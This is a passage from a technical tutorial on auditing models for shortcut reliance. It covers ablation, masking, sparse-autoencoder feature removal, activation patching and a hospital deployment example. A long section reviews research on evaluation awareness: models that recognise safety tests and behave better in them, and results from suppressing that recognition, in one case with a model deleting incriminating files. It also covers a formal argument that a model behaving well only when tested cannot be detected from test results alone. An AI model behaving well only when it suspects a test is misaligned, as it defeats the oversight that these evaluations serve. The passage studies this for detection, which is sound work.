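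It is less clear that these components switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them work against the main signal all the time, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They tested four language models that judged whether statements were true. They adjusted the main signal to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 contains no information about the answer and −1 is fully reversed, and found that another component's contribution roughly followed a straight line:

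contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the main signal. A negative γ means that the component pushes harder against the right answer as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative in 52 of those. The researchers had picked components whose outputs were linked to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ for other components. On either account, removing one component can make it look less important than it is.

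### Masking the input

Masking works best when the tester knows exactly where each cue is. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, arranged this by pasting pictures of ten types of clothing onto small photographs. They added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a colored square in the corner, a background whose subject was paired with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the images.

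After training, they tested each model on two kinds of masked image. Foreground-only images kept the clothing and replaced everything else with the dataset's average color. Shortcut-only images kept the square, the background or the tint and left out the clothing. The difference between the two accuracies is the model's foreground preference:

foreground preference = (accuracy on foreground-only images) − (accuracy on shortcut-only images).

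Both test sufficiency. On the masked images, a model with redundant pathways could score 90 percent using the clothing and 85 percent using the shortcut, a 5-point preference for the clothing. A model that scored 15 and 10 percent would have the same preference, although it could use neither kind of evidence well. Testers should report both accuracies as well as the difference.

Standard networks trained from scratch did better on the colored square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the clothing in only half of their training images. When the shortcut was a background or a tint, the networks mostly did better on the clothing if the shortcut was weakly linked to it, and on the shortcut if the link was strong.

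A mask can remove the square or the background without changing the clothing, but a tint covers the clothing too. As a result, when Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on extra foreground-only images, reliance on squares and strongly linked backgrounds clearly fell, but the results for tints were weaker and less consistent. If a cue covers the whole image, as brightness and compression do, a tester can make it the same in every image instead of masking it.

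The outline of a mask can also reveal what it covers. To make training images without clothing, the researchers covered each item with a circle, because a shirt-shaped mask would still show that a shirt was there. A tester who blacks out the lungs in an X-ray should likewise use a simple shape that doesn't follow their edges.

The same experiments compared masking with training that pushes a network's attribution maps toward the clothing. The map-based methods raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on masked images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, so the gains on those images are probably somewhat overstated. Still, a network's maps can improve much more than its behavior.

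#### A control for masking

Masks need a control of the same size, just as counterfactual edits do. Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, used one to audit three models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the drugs bind in a known pocket. The researchers altered amino acids in the pocket, then altered the same number elsewhere in the chain, and compared the typical shifts in the model's output:

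score = (shift from the pocket) / (shift from the pocket + shift from elsewhere).

A score of 0.5 means both changes had the same effect. The researchers either replaced each chosen amino acid with a mask symbol or swapped it for a chemically similar one.

| Model | AUC | Score with mask symbols | Score with similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
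| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

TAPB scored highest but was not the most accurate model. The three models ranked in the same order with both replacements, but only TAPB scored above 0.5, and only with similar amino acids. With mask symbols, all three models responded more to changes outside the pocket than inside it.

The control may be partly responsible for this. Amino acids in the pocket tend to be next to one another, but the control changes were scattered along the chain, which may have disrupted more of it. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest controls with the same layout as the pocket. The equivalent control for an X-ray would mask an area of the same shape in another part of the image.

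### Erasing a concept from the activations

Some cues are spread so widely through the input that no mask can remove them, as with the patient's sex in a chest X-ray. A tester with access to the model's activations can try to remove the information there:

1. Run the model on labeled examples and save the activations from one layer.
2. Find the direction in those activations that best predicts the concept.
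3. Subtract each example's component along that direction, so that a linear probe can no longer predict the concept.
4. Let the model finish its calculation from the changed activations, and measure its accuracy.

The two patients described earlier have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the difference between the two numbers reveals the patient's race. Erasing that difference turns both into (2, 2). If the disease score is the sum of the two numbers, it is 4 for both patients before and after, so the model did not need the information about race. If the score is the first number, the patients score 3 and 1 before the change and both score 2 afterward, so the gap between them depended on that information.

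Kim and colleagues found with their X-ray models that this kind of erasure can leave traces of a concept. Later layers might use those traces, so steady accuracy afterward is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because the erased direction may also contain signs of disease. If women in the data have the disease more often, the direction that predicts sex will partly predict the disease.

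Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that methods for editing out a concept need labeled data in which the shortcut and the intended feature do not always occur together. If every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no one else does, the same direction predicts both.

### Switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In symbols,

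x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where x is the list of activations, each v is a pattern in the dictionary and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Most of the strengths are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers call the patterns features, a narrower use of the word than in "intended feature." To switch one off, a tester sets its f to zero and leaves the rest alone, including ε.

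Marks and colleagues used SAEs to remove a shortcut from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no conflict items. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's answers, and keep those with a large effect. There were 67.
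2. Look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55, such as features that promote words associated with women.
3. Switch off the rejected features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and published how often its answers matched each person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. The accuracies below on agreement and conflict items are calculated from those two figures.

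| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Switching off the features raised accuracy on conflict items by 60 points, without any labeled conflict items for training. Most of the original classifier's mistakes therefore depended on the rejected features. The same approach did not work with single neurons, because the researchers could not tell what the neurons represented. Even removing 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data raised profession accuracy to only 75.5 percent.

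This was an easy case in some ways. The model was small, the task had only two occupations, and the researchers who judged the features already knew that gender was the shortcut. A team looking for an unknown cue might not recognize the features that represent it.

#### Tests since 2024

A benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) turned SHIFT into an automatic test. *AbsTopK* (2025) defines the score as the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

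SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended concept − accuracy before).

By this formula, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automatic version scores much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests it on a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model. The average score was 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500 removed. The comparison is only rough because the models and the ways of choosing features differ.

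Chanin's main finding is that the score is a poor way to compare SAEs. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when the test removed 10 features. When the test removed 500, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). Chanin recommends against using the benchmark. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better SCR scores for a new way of training SAEs, but given the audit, these are weak evidence that the new SAEs remove shortcuts more reliably.

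Other tests suggest that removing a single feature is often not enough to change a model's prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) switched off eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, and none of the predictions changed. The evidence appeared to be spread over several features and parts of the image.

The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the same image models with different random seeds and paired features that pointed in similar directions. Removing one feature of a pair had nearly the same effect as removing the other in 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Testers who find that "the drain feature" matters should repeat the removal with a second SAE. They should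 also judge any removal by its effect on conflict items, not by the feature's label.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching needs a pair of inputs like those in a counterfactual test. Suppose a model answers "collapsed" for an X-ray with a drain and "healthy" for the same X-ray with the drain erased. The tester can then look for the part of the model that carries the difference:

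1. Run the model on both images and save the activations.
2. Run it again on the image without the drain, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the image with the drain.
3. Record how far the output moves toward "collapsed."
4. Repeat in the opposite direction, copying activations from the image without the drain into the run with it.
5. Do the same for other components and layers.

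If the copy in step 2 brings back "collapsed," the component is sufficient to carry the drain's effect, given everything else in that run. If the copy in step 4 removes "collapsed," the component is necessary for it. The effect of a patch is

(output with the copied activations) − (output of the same run without them).

Testers can also keep a whole group of components and replace everything else with average activations. Marks and colleagues call the result faithfulness:

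faithfulness = (performance with only the group − performance with nothing) / (normal performance − performance with nothing).

They then keep everything except the group and calculate the same ratio. In the collapsed-lung example, faithfulness is (92 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.93 for the shortcut pathway alone and (93 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.96 for everything except the shortcut. An explanation that mentioned only the shortcut would pass the sufficiency test, and only the second ratio would show that it left out another complete pathway.

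When Pythia-70M chose verbs to agree with their subjects, fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features accounted for most of its performance, and removing a few of them eliminated that performance. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

### A patching test for database queries

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used patching to check whether a model follows the intended method. The model's task is to turn an English request into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy," it has to write `SELECT website FROM backup`. The request contains only synonyms for "website" and "backup," so the model is supposed to look up the real names in the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns.

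The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schema in its prompts and one without. Exact match is the share of queries that are entirely correct, and field accuracy is the share of table and column names that are correct.

| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
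| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained and tested without the schema still got 93.5 percent of the names right, so it must have learned which names usually go with which words. Field accuracy alone would make it look almost as good as the other model. But Habibi and colleagues overstate this when they call its failure "invisible to accuracy metrics," because the two models differed by 22 points on exact match. When each was tested under its own training conditions, the model without the schema scored 72.1 percent and the other scored 94.0 percent.

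Their mechanistic test uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. A model passes on a pair if it meets three conditions:

1. Changing the word shifts the model's preference between the right and wrong names by more than a set amount.
2. Copying the activations at that word from the original run into the altered run restores at least 90 percent of the shift, in at least one layer.
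3. The layer that works most often across all pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other model on 59. The table breaks these results down by type of replacement word. The last two columns show how much more the schema-trained model's preference shifted than the other model's, as reported in the paper's text and in its results table.

| Replacement word | Passed, trained with schema | Passed, trained without | Extra shift, text | Extra shift, table |
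|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, a column name in training | 55% | 25% | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Synonym, never a column name | 80% | 45% | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated, both words column names in training | 75% | 70% | not given | 0.51 |
| Unrelated, neither word a column name | 95% | 85% | 1.61 | 2.28 |
| Unrelated, one of each | 75% | 70% | 2.35 | 0.77 |
| All | 76% | 59% | 1.23 | 0.93 |

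The text and the table give different sizes for the effect, both overall and for two kinds of unrelated word. The pass rates also overlap a lot. Each kind of word has only 20 pairs, so the difference between 75 and 70 percent is one pair. Across all 100 pairs, the 95 percent Wilson intervals are about 67 to 83 percent and 49 to 68 percent.

The 59 percent is the bigger problem, because a model that never saw a schema in training is a natural negative control and should almost never pass a good test for a schema-reading mechanism. The rules seem too easy to pass. The first counts a shift in either direction, even one toward the wrong name. The second allows any layer, and copying the activations at the changed word in the earliest layer is almost the same as putting the original word back, so it would restore most of the shift in any model that responded to the word at all.

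The schema-trained model still did better at every other threshold the researchers tried, by 10 to 20 points, so the test detects some real difference between the models. But passing on one pair does not show that a model looked up the name. The 17-point gap is also smaller than the gap in exact match.

A simple ablation of the input gives clearer evidence. When the researchers removed the schema from the prompts of the model trained with it, exact match fell from 94.0 percent to zero. Some of that fall may be due to the unfamiliar prompt, since adding a schema to the prompts of the model trained without one also lowered exact match, from 72.1 to 10.4 percent, even though it gave the model more information.

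### When the ablation itself causes the change

As the SQL results suggest, a model may fail after an ablation because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. The same problem can occur when a tester ablates an activation. Suppose a component's activation is 10 when the input statement is true and 2 when it is false. The neutral value is 6, halfway between. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where 10 is a strength of 1 and 2 is a strength of −1, setting the activation to zero gives −1.5. This reverses the signal and pushes it beyond its normal range, when the tester meant to remove it. Using the dataset's average doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on the proportion of true statements in the dataset.

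It is safer to use values that the component takes on real inputs, and to try several strengths between normal and reversed. If the output changes steadily over that range, the result is less likely to come from an impossible state. Ablating a component that should not matter also helps, as a control. Developers who control training can also include some masked inputs so that the model has seen masks before the test, but this produces a different model from one trained without them.

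#### Features that carry more than one concept

Switching off a feature that responds to both drains and collapsed lungs removes some of the intended evidence along with the shortcut. Accuracy falls, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model needed the drain. To check for this, the tester can measure the feature's activity on images of collapsed and healthy lungs, each with and without a drain. A feature that responds only to drains should be equally active for both kinds of lung. After switching it off, the tester should also measure accuracy on images without a drain, where the removal should make little difference.

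The opposite problem is that the cue can remain after the removal. Marks and colleagues' SAEs failed to reproduce 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could survive in that part. If the model still follows the cue after the tester switches off every feature linked to it, the tester can remove the unreproduced part too. That may do a lot of other damage, so this step needs a control.

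#### Patches that open an unused route

A patch combines activations from two inputs, and the combination may never occur in normal use. Suppose the model normally sends information about the drain through component A. Component B could carry it too, but on ordinary images component C keeps B inactive. If a patch disturbs C, B may switch on and carry the information. The patch then restores the answer "collapsed," and the tester wrongly concludes that the model normally uses the route through B. Habibi and colleagues warn that patching can restore an answer through such "confounding pathways" and recommend checking the result with other methods.

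One check is to repeat the patch while holding B at its value from an ordinary run. If the answer no longer returns, the effect depended on B. Gong and colleagues used this kind of freezing on GPT-2 small. After they removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin for the right name fell sharply. A second check is to remove B from an unpatched run. If nothing changes, the model probably does not normally need B, though a backup could be hiding its effect. Path patching narrows down the route by sending the copied activations along one chosen connection at a time.

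### Testing without access to the weights

A hospital that uses a vendor's model through a website can mask the input and read the answers. It can run the foreground-only and shortcut-only tests, remove two cues at once to look for redundancy, and use control masks. These tests can show that visible evidence is necessary or sufficient for the model's answers.

The hospital cannot erase a concept, switch off features or patch activations, because each requires reading and changing numbers inside the model. So it cannot test whether the model relies on a cue that is too widespread to mask or edit, find out which component carries a shortcut, or tell whether one component has compensated for another. Running the internal tests on a similar open model would not help much, since two models with the same accuracy can use different pathways.

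Some vendors provide a model's features but not its weights. The hospital could then erase a concept from the features and train its own classifier on the rest, as Kim and colleagues did, but the result would describe the new classifier, not the vendor's. A better option is to ask the vendor to run the internal tests while the hospital chooses the cues, controls and images. Outsiders cannot suppress a language model's internal signs that it recognizes a test, so they have to look for changes in its behavior.

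## When the model may be responding to the test itself

In a safety test, researchers give a language model a chance to do harm, such as by deleting evidence, and count how often it does. The misleading cue can be any sign that the situation is a test, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or an obviously fake reply. A model that behaves well because it noticed the sign might behave worse in real use, where the sign is missing. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness.

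Suppose a model recognizes 30 percent of tests as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percent, but the rate would be 2 percent in real use that it doesn't mistake for a test. Very different models can produce the same average, as with accuracy on agreement and conflict items.

| Model | Tests recognized | Misbehavior, recognized tests | Misbehavior, other tests | Test reports | Real use |
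|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same everywhere | 30% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Behaves better in recognized tests | 30% | 0% | 2% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Recognizes nearly every test | 93% | 0% | 20% | 1.4% | 20% |

The reported rate can also fall without any improvement in behavior. If a new version of the second model recognized 80 percent of tests, its reported rate would drop to 0.4 percent while its rate in real use stayed at 2 percent.

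### Why comparing runs is not enough

A tester could compare runs in which the model recognized that it was being tested with runs in which it didn't. In 1,000 runs of the second model, the tester would find no misbehavior in the 300 runs with recognition and 14 cases in the other 700. This would look like evidence that recognizing a test improves the model's behavior.

But perhaps the 300 scenarios were so crude that the model recognized them as tests, and the wrongdoing in them was so blatant that it would have refused anyway. Recognition would then make no difference, and the rate in real use with the same mix of scenarios would be 1.4 percent rather than 2 percent, even though the counts are the same in both cases.

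The tester also has to know which tests the model recognized, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Even when it does mention one, recognizing the test may not be why it behaved well. For example, a model that reasons about a request before answering may be more likely both to identify it as a possible test and to refuse it.

A counterfactual test would keep the scenario fixed and change only whether the model recognizes it as a test. This is hard to do by editing the prompt, because a sentence assuring the model that the situation is real could itself suggest a test. Researchers therefore try to change the model's internal representation of being in a test.

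### Measuring recognition

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures in two ways whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another language model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's software tools. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm.

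Unprompted awareness is how often a model brings up the possibility of a test on its own. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Mentioning a test does not always mean that a model believes it is being tested, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

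The model playing the user could go back and try a different approach if the assistant became suspicious. Counting only the last attempt would understate awareness, so the researchers also averaged it over all attempts.

Prompted awareness is how well a model can identify a test when asked. The researchers showed it two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which came from the test. They also showed it single transcripts and asked whether each came from a test.

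To find out how models recognized the tests, Souly and colleagues took real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran them in the simulation. On these tasks, the best model picked the simulated transcript from a pair 62 percent of the time, and most models did worse than chance, so the simulation seemed fairly realistic. Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and they often cited the high stakes as the reason.

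If a model recognizes a test by its task, that matters less when the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. But the researchers think that nobody is yet using models for many of these high-stakes tasks, so there are few real transcripts of them to compare with the tests.

#### Fewer mentions, better recognition

The institute also tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the results in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks.

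| Model | Mentioned a test | Picked the test from a pair | Recognized a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as the older models but was better at identifying them. A drop in mentions is therefore weak evidence that tests have become more convincing. The last column is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model mistook real use for a test. The mention rates also can't be compared with those in the case study, where Sonnet 4.5's rate was more than twice as high.

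The same system card confirms that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6. Apollo received two early versions in January 2026. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against it. The institute recorded mentions of a possible test in only 2.3 percent of interactions with an early version of the same model, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the test.

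### What models represent and what they write

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal and written signs that a model recognized an evaluation, using six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They began with 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two versions and used the resulting direction as a probe.

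The probe distinguished real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer in each model. The messages and questions also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may have picked up some of those differences. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the 16 pairs were matched in style, length and topic. Reporting only the best layer probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

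Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored 3,000 answers from each model for written signs of awareness, on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). Only 0.17 to 6.1 percent of answers scored above zero.

The probe and the mentions barely agreed on individual prompts. Their rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe. A tester who used the probe to sort runs into recognized and unrecognized would therefore get very different groups from one who used mentions.

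Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations toward the "evaluation" end of the direction while the models answered. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and many empty answers. The direction can therefore influence what some models write about tests, though it does not predict when they will write it. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved more safely.

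The researchers also tested several training stages of the two Olmo models. The probe worked to some extent on the base models, before any fine-tuning, and improved after the first stage of fine-tuning. The ability to tell evaluations from real use therefore does not come only from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Suppressing recognition and repeating the test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes experiments that weaken the representation of a test and measure the effect on behavior. They work like this:

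1. Find directions in the activations that may represent being in a test. Anthropic used ten sparse autoencoder features, for concepts such as fiction and fake content, and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts.
2. Push the activations away from one of these directions while the model responds to a scenario.
3. Count how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves.
4. Repeat the experiment with random features, pushing equally hard.

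The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios. The last column gives the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without suppression.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehavior, normal | Misbehavior, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities for research sabotage | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
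| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first set, pushing the model away from ten random features caused no misbehavior, so the increase was not just the effect of disturbing the model. The highest rate is less certain, because it is the largest of up to 14 results and comes from only 100 scenarios. A rate of 8 or 9 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 16 percent, which includes Sonnet 4's rate. So recognition could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 in this set, but in the sabotage scenarios most of the improvement remained after suppression.

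Anthropic discusses other explanations. A direction might represent ethical behavior as well as tests, although the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad conduct. Suppression might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one run, the model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation it usually writes in such cases. Even if recognizing a test improves the model's behavior, the model need not be deceiving anyone, because the test could simply remind it of its ethical principles.

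To see whether the features matter when nobody interferes with them, Anthropic recorded their activity in 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model. In runs without any mention of a test, the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the ordinary variation in behavior between runs.

#### Results for later models

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made its control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Suppressing one test-related direction moderately increased misbehavior in simulated conversations, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. The rate of misbehavior was higher than for Opus 4.5 without suppression but lower than for Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other directions or the controls had much smaller effects.

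Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, the same suspicion would help protect against misuse outside tests, and the rate under suppression would overestimate real misbehavior. The rate could also be too low if suppression leaves some of the model's recognition of the test intact. It therefore measures how much behavior depends on one direction, and cannot simply replace the 2 percent in the first example.

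*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes similar results. Suppressing evaluation awareness made that model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Its misbehavior stayed below the normal rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. All of these suppression results come from Anthropic, which makes the models.

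### What a finite set of tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a formal argument that tests of behavior cannot always reveal a model's disposition. Consider one model that behaves well everywhere and another that behaves well only in tests. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behavior in only a finite set of situations.
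2. A model's behavior can depend on signs that distinguish tests from real use.
3. The two models behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

Every possible test result is then equally likely for both models, so repeating the same tests can never tell them apart.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. Testers could not tell apart two models that behave identically in all tested situations, even if neither model could recognize a test. Recognizing a test matters because it lets a model behave differently in exactly the situations that testers don't see.

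Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent is always careful, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
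| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only around guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

As in the star and moon pictures, there are no conflict items, so the tests cannot reveal which agent relies on the guardrails.

#### How well the assumptions hold

The first assumption is true of any real test. To show that the second is realistic, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not. With the original wording of the instructions, the model gave the right label for every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it was right in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, mainly because it often gave no valid label. Teaching the model to respond to the announcement was easy, but testers could have noticed something odd by varying the wording. The experiment does not show that ordinary training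 produces this behavior, since Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do it deliberately.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because it requires the second model to behave perfectly in every test. A model that recognizes 80 percent of tests and misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest would misbehave about four times in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in those runs is about 2 percent. If the unrecognized tests resemble real use, testers can still detect the problem, but they need five times as many runs.

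The argument also does not show how likely a particular model is to behave well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behavior implies deception or that behavioral tests are useless.

### What realistic tests and internal evidence add

More realistic tests give the model less information about whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behavior can then differ:

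V ≤ √(2 × I).

Here V is the largest possible difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behavior. I is the information in the model's input about whether the model is being tested or used. If tests and real use are equally common, I ranges from 0 (no information) to 0.69 (the input always reveals which it is). At I = 0.02, the rate of misbehavior could differ by up to 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 point requires I ≤ 0.00005, so the formula is of little practical help with rare misbehavior.

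A model that can tell tests from real conversations only slightly better than chance can still have a serious problem that tests miss. Suppose 24 percent of real conversations contain a sign that never appears in tests, and tests and real conversations are otherwise alike. If a model had to pick the test from a pair containing one of each, it could use the sign in 24 percent of pairs and would have to guess in the rest. It would be right 24 + 38 = 62 percent of the time, the same as the best result when the UK institute simulated its real coding tasks. If the model misbehaved whenever it saw the sign, and only then, it would misbehave in none of the tests and in 24 percent of real conversations.

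Testers can reduce this risk by taking scenarios from real use, as the institute did with its coding tasks, so that the tests contain more of the signs found in real conversations. This is harder for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

Internal evidence also helps because activations may reveal a difference between two models that their behavior does not. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting such evidence but does not claim that current tools can guarantee anything. As with other internal interventions, researchers may change one part of a model while another part carries the same information.

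If suppression has no effect, the tester needs a positive control, such as the same procedure run on a model known to behave differently in tests. Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's activations made it act more as it would in deployment.

The tester can then report three rates for each set of scenarios: normal, with recognition suppressed, and with a random direction suppressed. If these are 0, 8 and 0 percent, the good behavior seems to depend partly on recognizing the test, and the normal rate may underestimate the rate in real use. If all three are zero and the positive control worked, recognition is less likely to explain the result, at least in those scenarios.

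## Deciding whether the model is safe to deploy

Suppose an emergency department wants to use model C to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The model gets 97.9 percent of agreement items and 40 percent of conflict items right. The hospital can work toward a decision in this order:

1. State which mistakes would harm patients, and the lowest performance the hospital would accept.
2. Estimate how often the cue will agree with the correct answer in deployment.
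3. Measure the model's accuracy on agreement and conflict items.
4. Project how accurate the model will be in deployment and how much harm its mistakes will do.
5. Compare the projection with the limits in the written test plan and choose what to do.

The harm in the first step depends on how the hospital uses the model's answer. If "healthy" moves an X-ray to the back of the queue, a patient whose collapsed lung the model missed could wait for hours, while a false alarm might take up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. The hospital should also compare the model with its current routine, to check that patients wouldn't be treated later than they are now.

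### How often the cue must agree with the diagnosis

Suppose the hospital requires 90 percent accuracy. The formula that splits accuracy into agreement and conflict items also works for a planned site, with q as the share of agreement items there. Solving it for q gives the break-even share:

q = (t − y)/(x − y) = (0.90 − 0.40)/(0.979 − 0.40) = 0.864.

Here t is the required accuracy, x is the accuracy on agreement items, and y is the accuracy on conflict items. The drain must match the diagnosis in at least 86.4 percent of X-rays.

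If the 40 percent comes from 100 conflict items, its margin of error is 9.6 points, so the true figure could be as low as 30.4 percent. The break-even share would then be about 88.3 percent.

| Cue agrees with the diagnosis | Projected accuracy, conflict accuracy 40% | Projected accuracy, conflict accuracy 30.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 92% | 91% |
| 85% | 89% | 88% |
| 80% | 86% | 84% |
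| 50% | 69% | 64% |

To estimate q, the hospital needs a random sample of recent patients, with a confirmed diagnosis for each and whether the patient had a drain at the time of the X-ray. The hospital doesn't need to run the model. If the drain matches the diagnosis in 360 of 400 patients, q is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The low end of that range, 87.1 percent, is above the first break-even share but below the more cautious one. With a sample of 1,500 and the same 90 percent result, the low end would be above both.

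### When the accuracies do not carry over

The projection assumes that C will be as accurate on each kind of item as it was in testing. This can fail if image quality or severity differs from the test. It can also fail if the mix of conflict items changes, because C's 40 percent accuracy on them is an average of 30 percent on collapsed lungs without a drain and 55 percent on healthy lungs with one.

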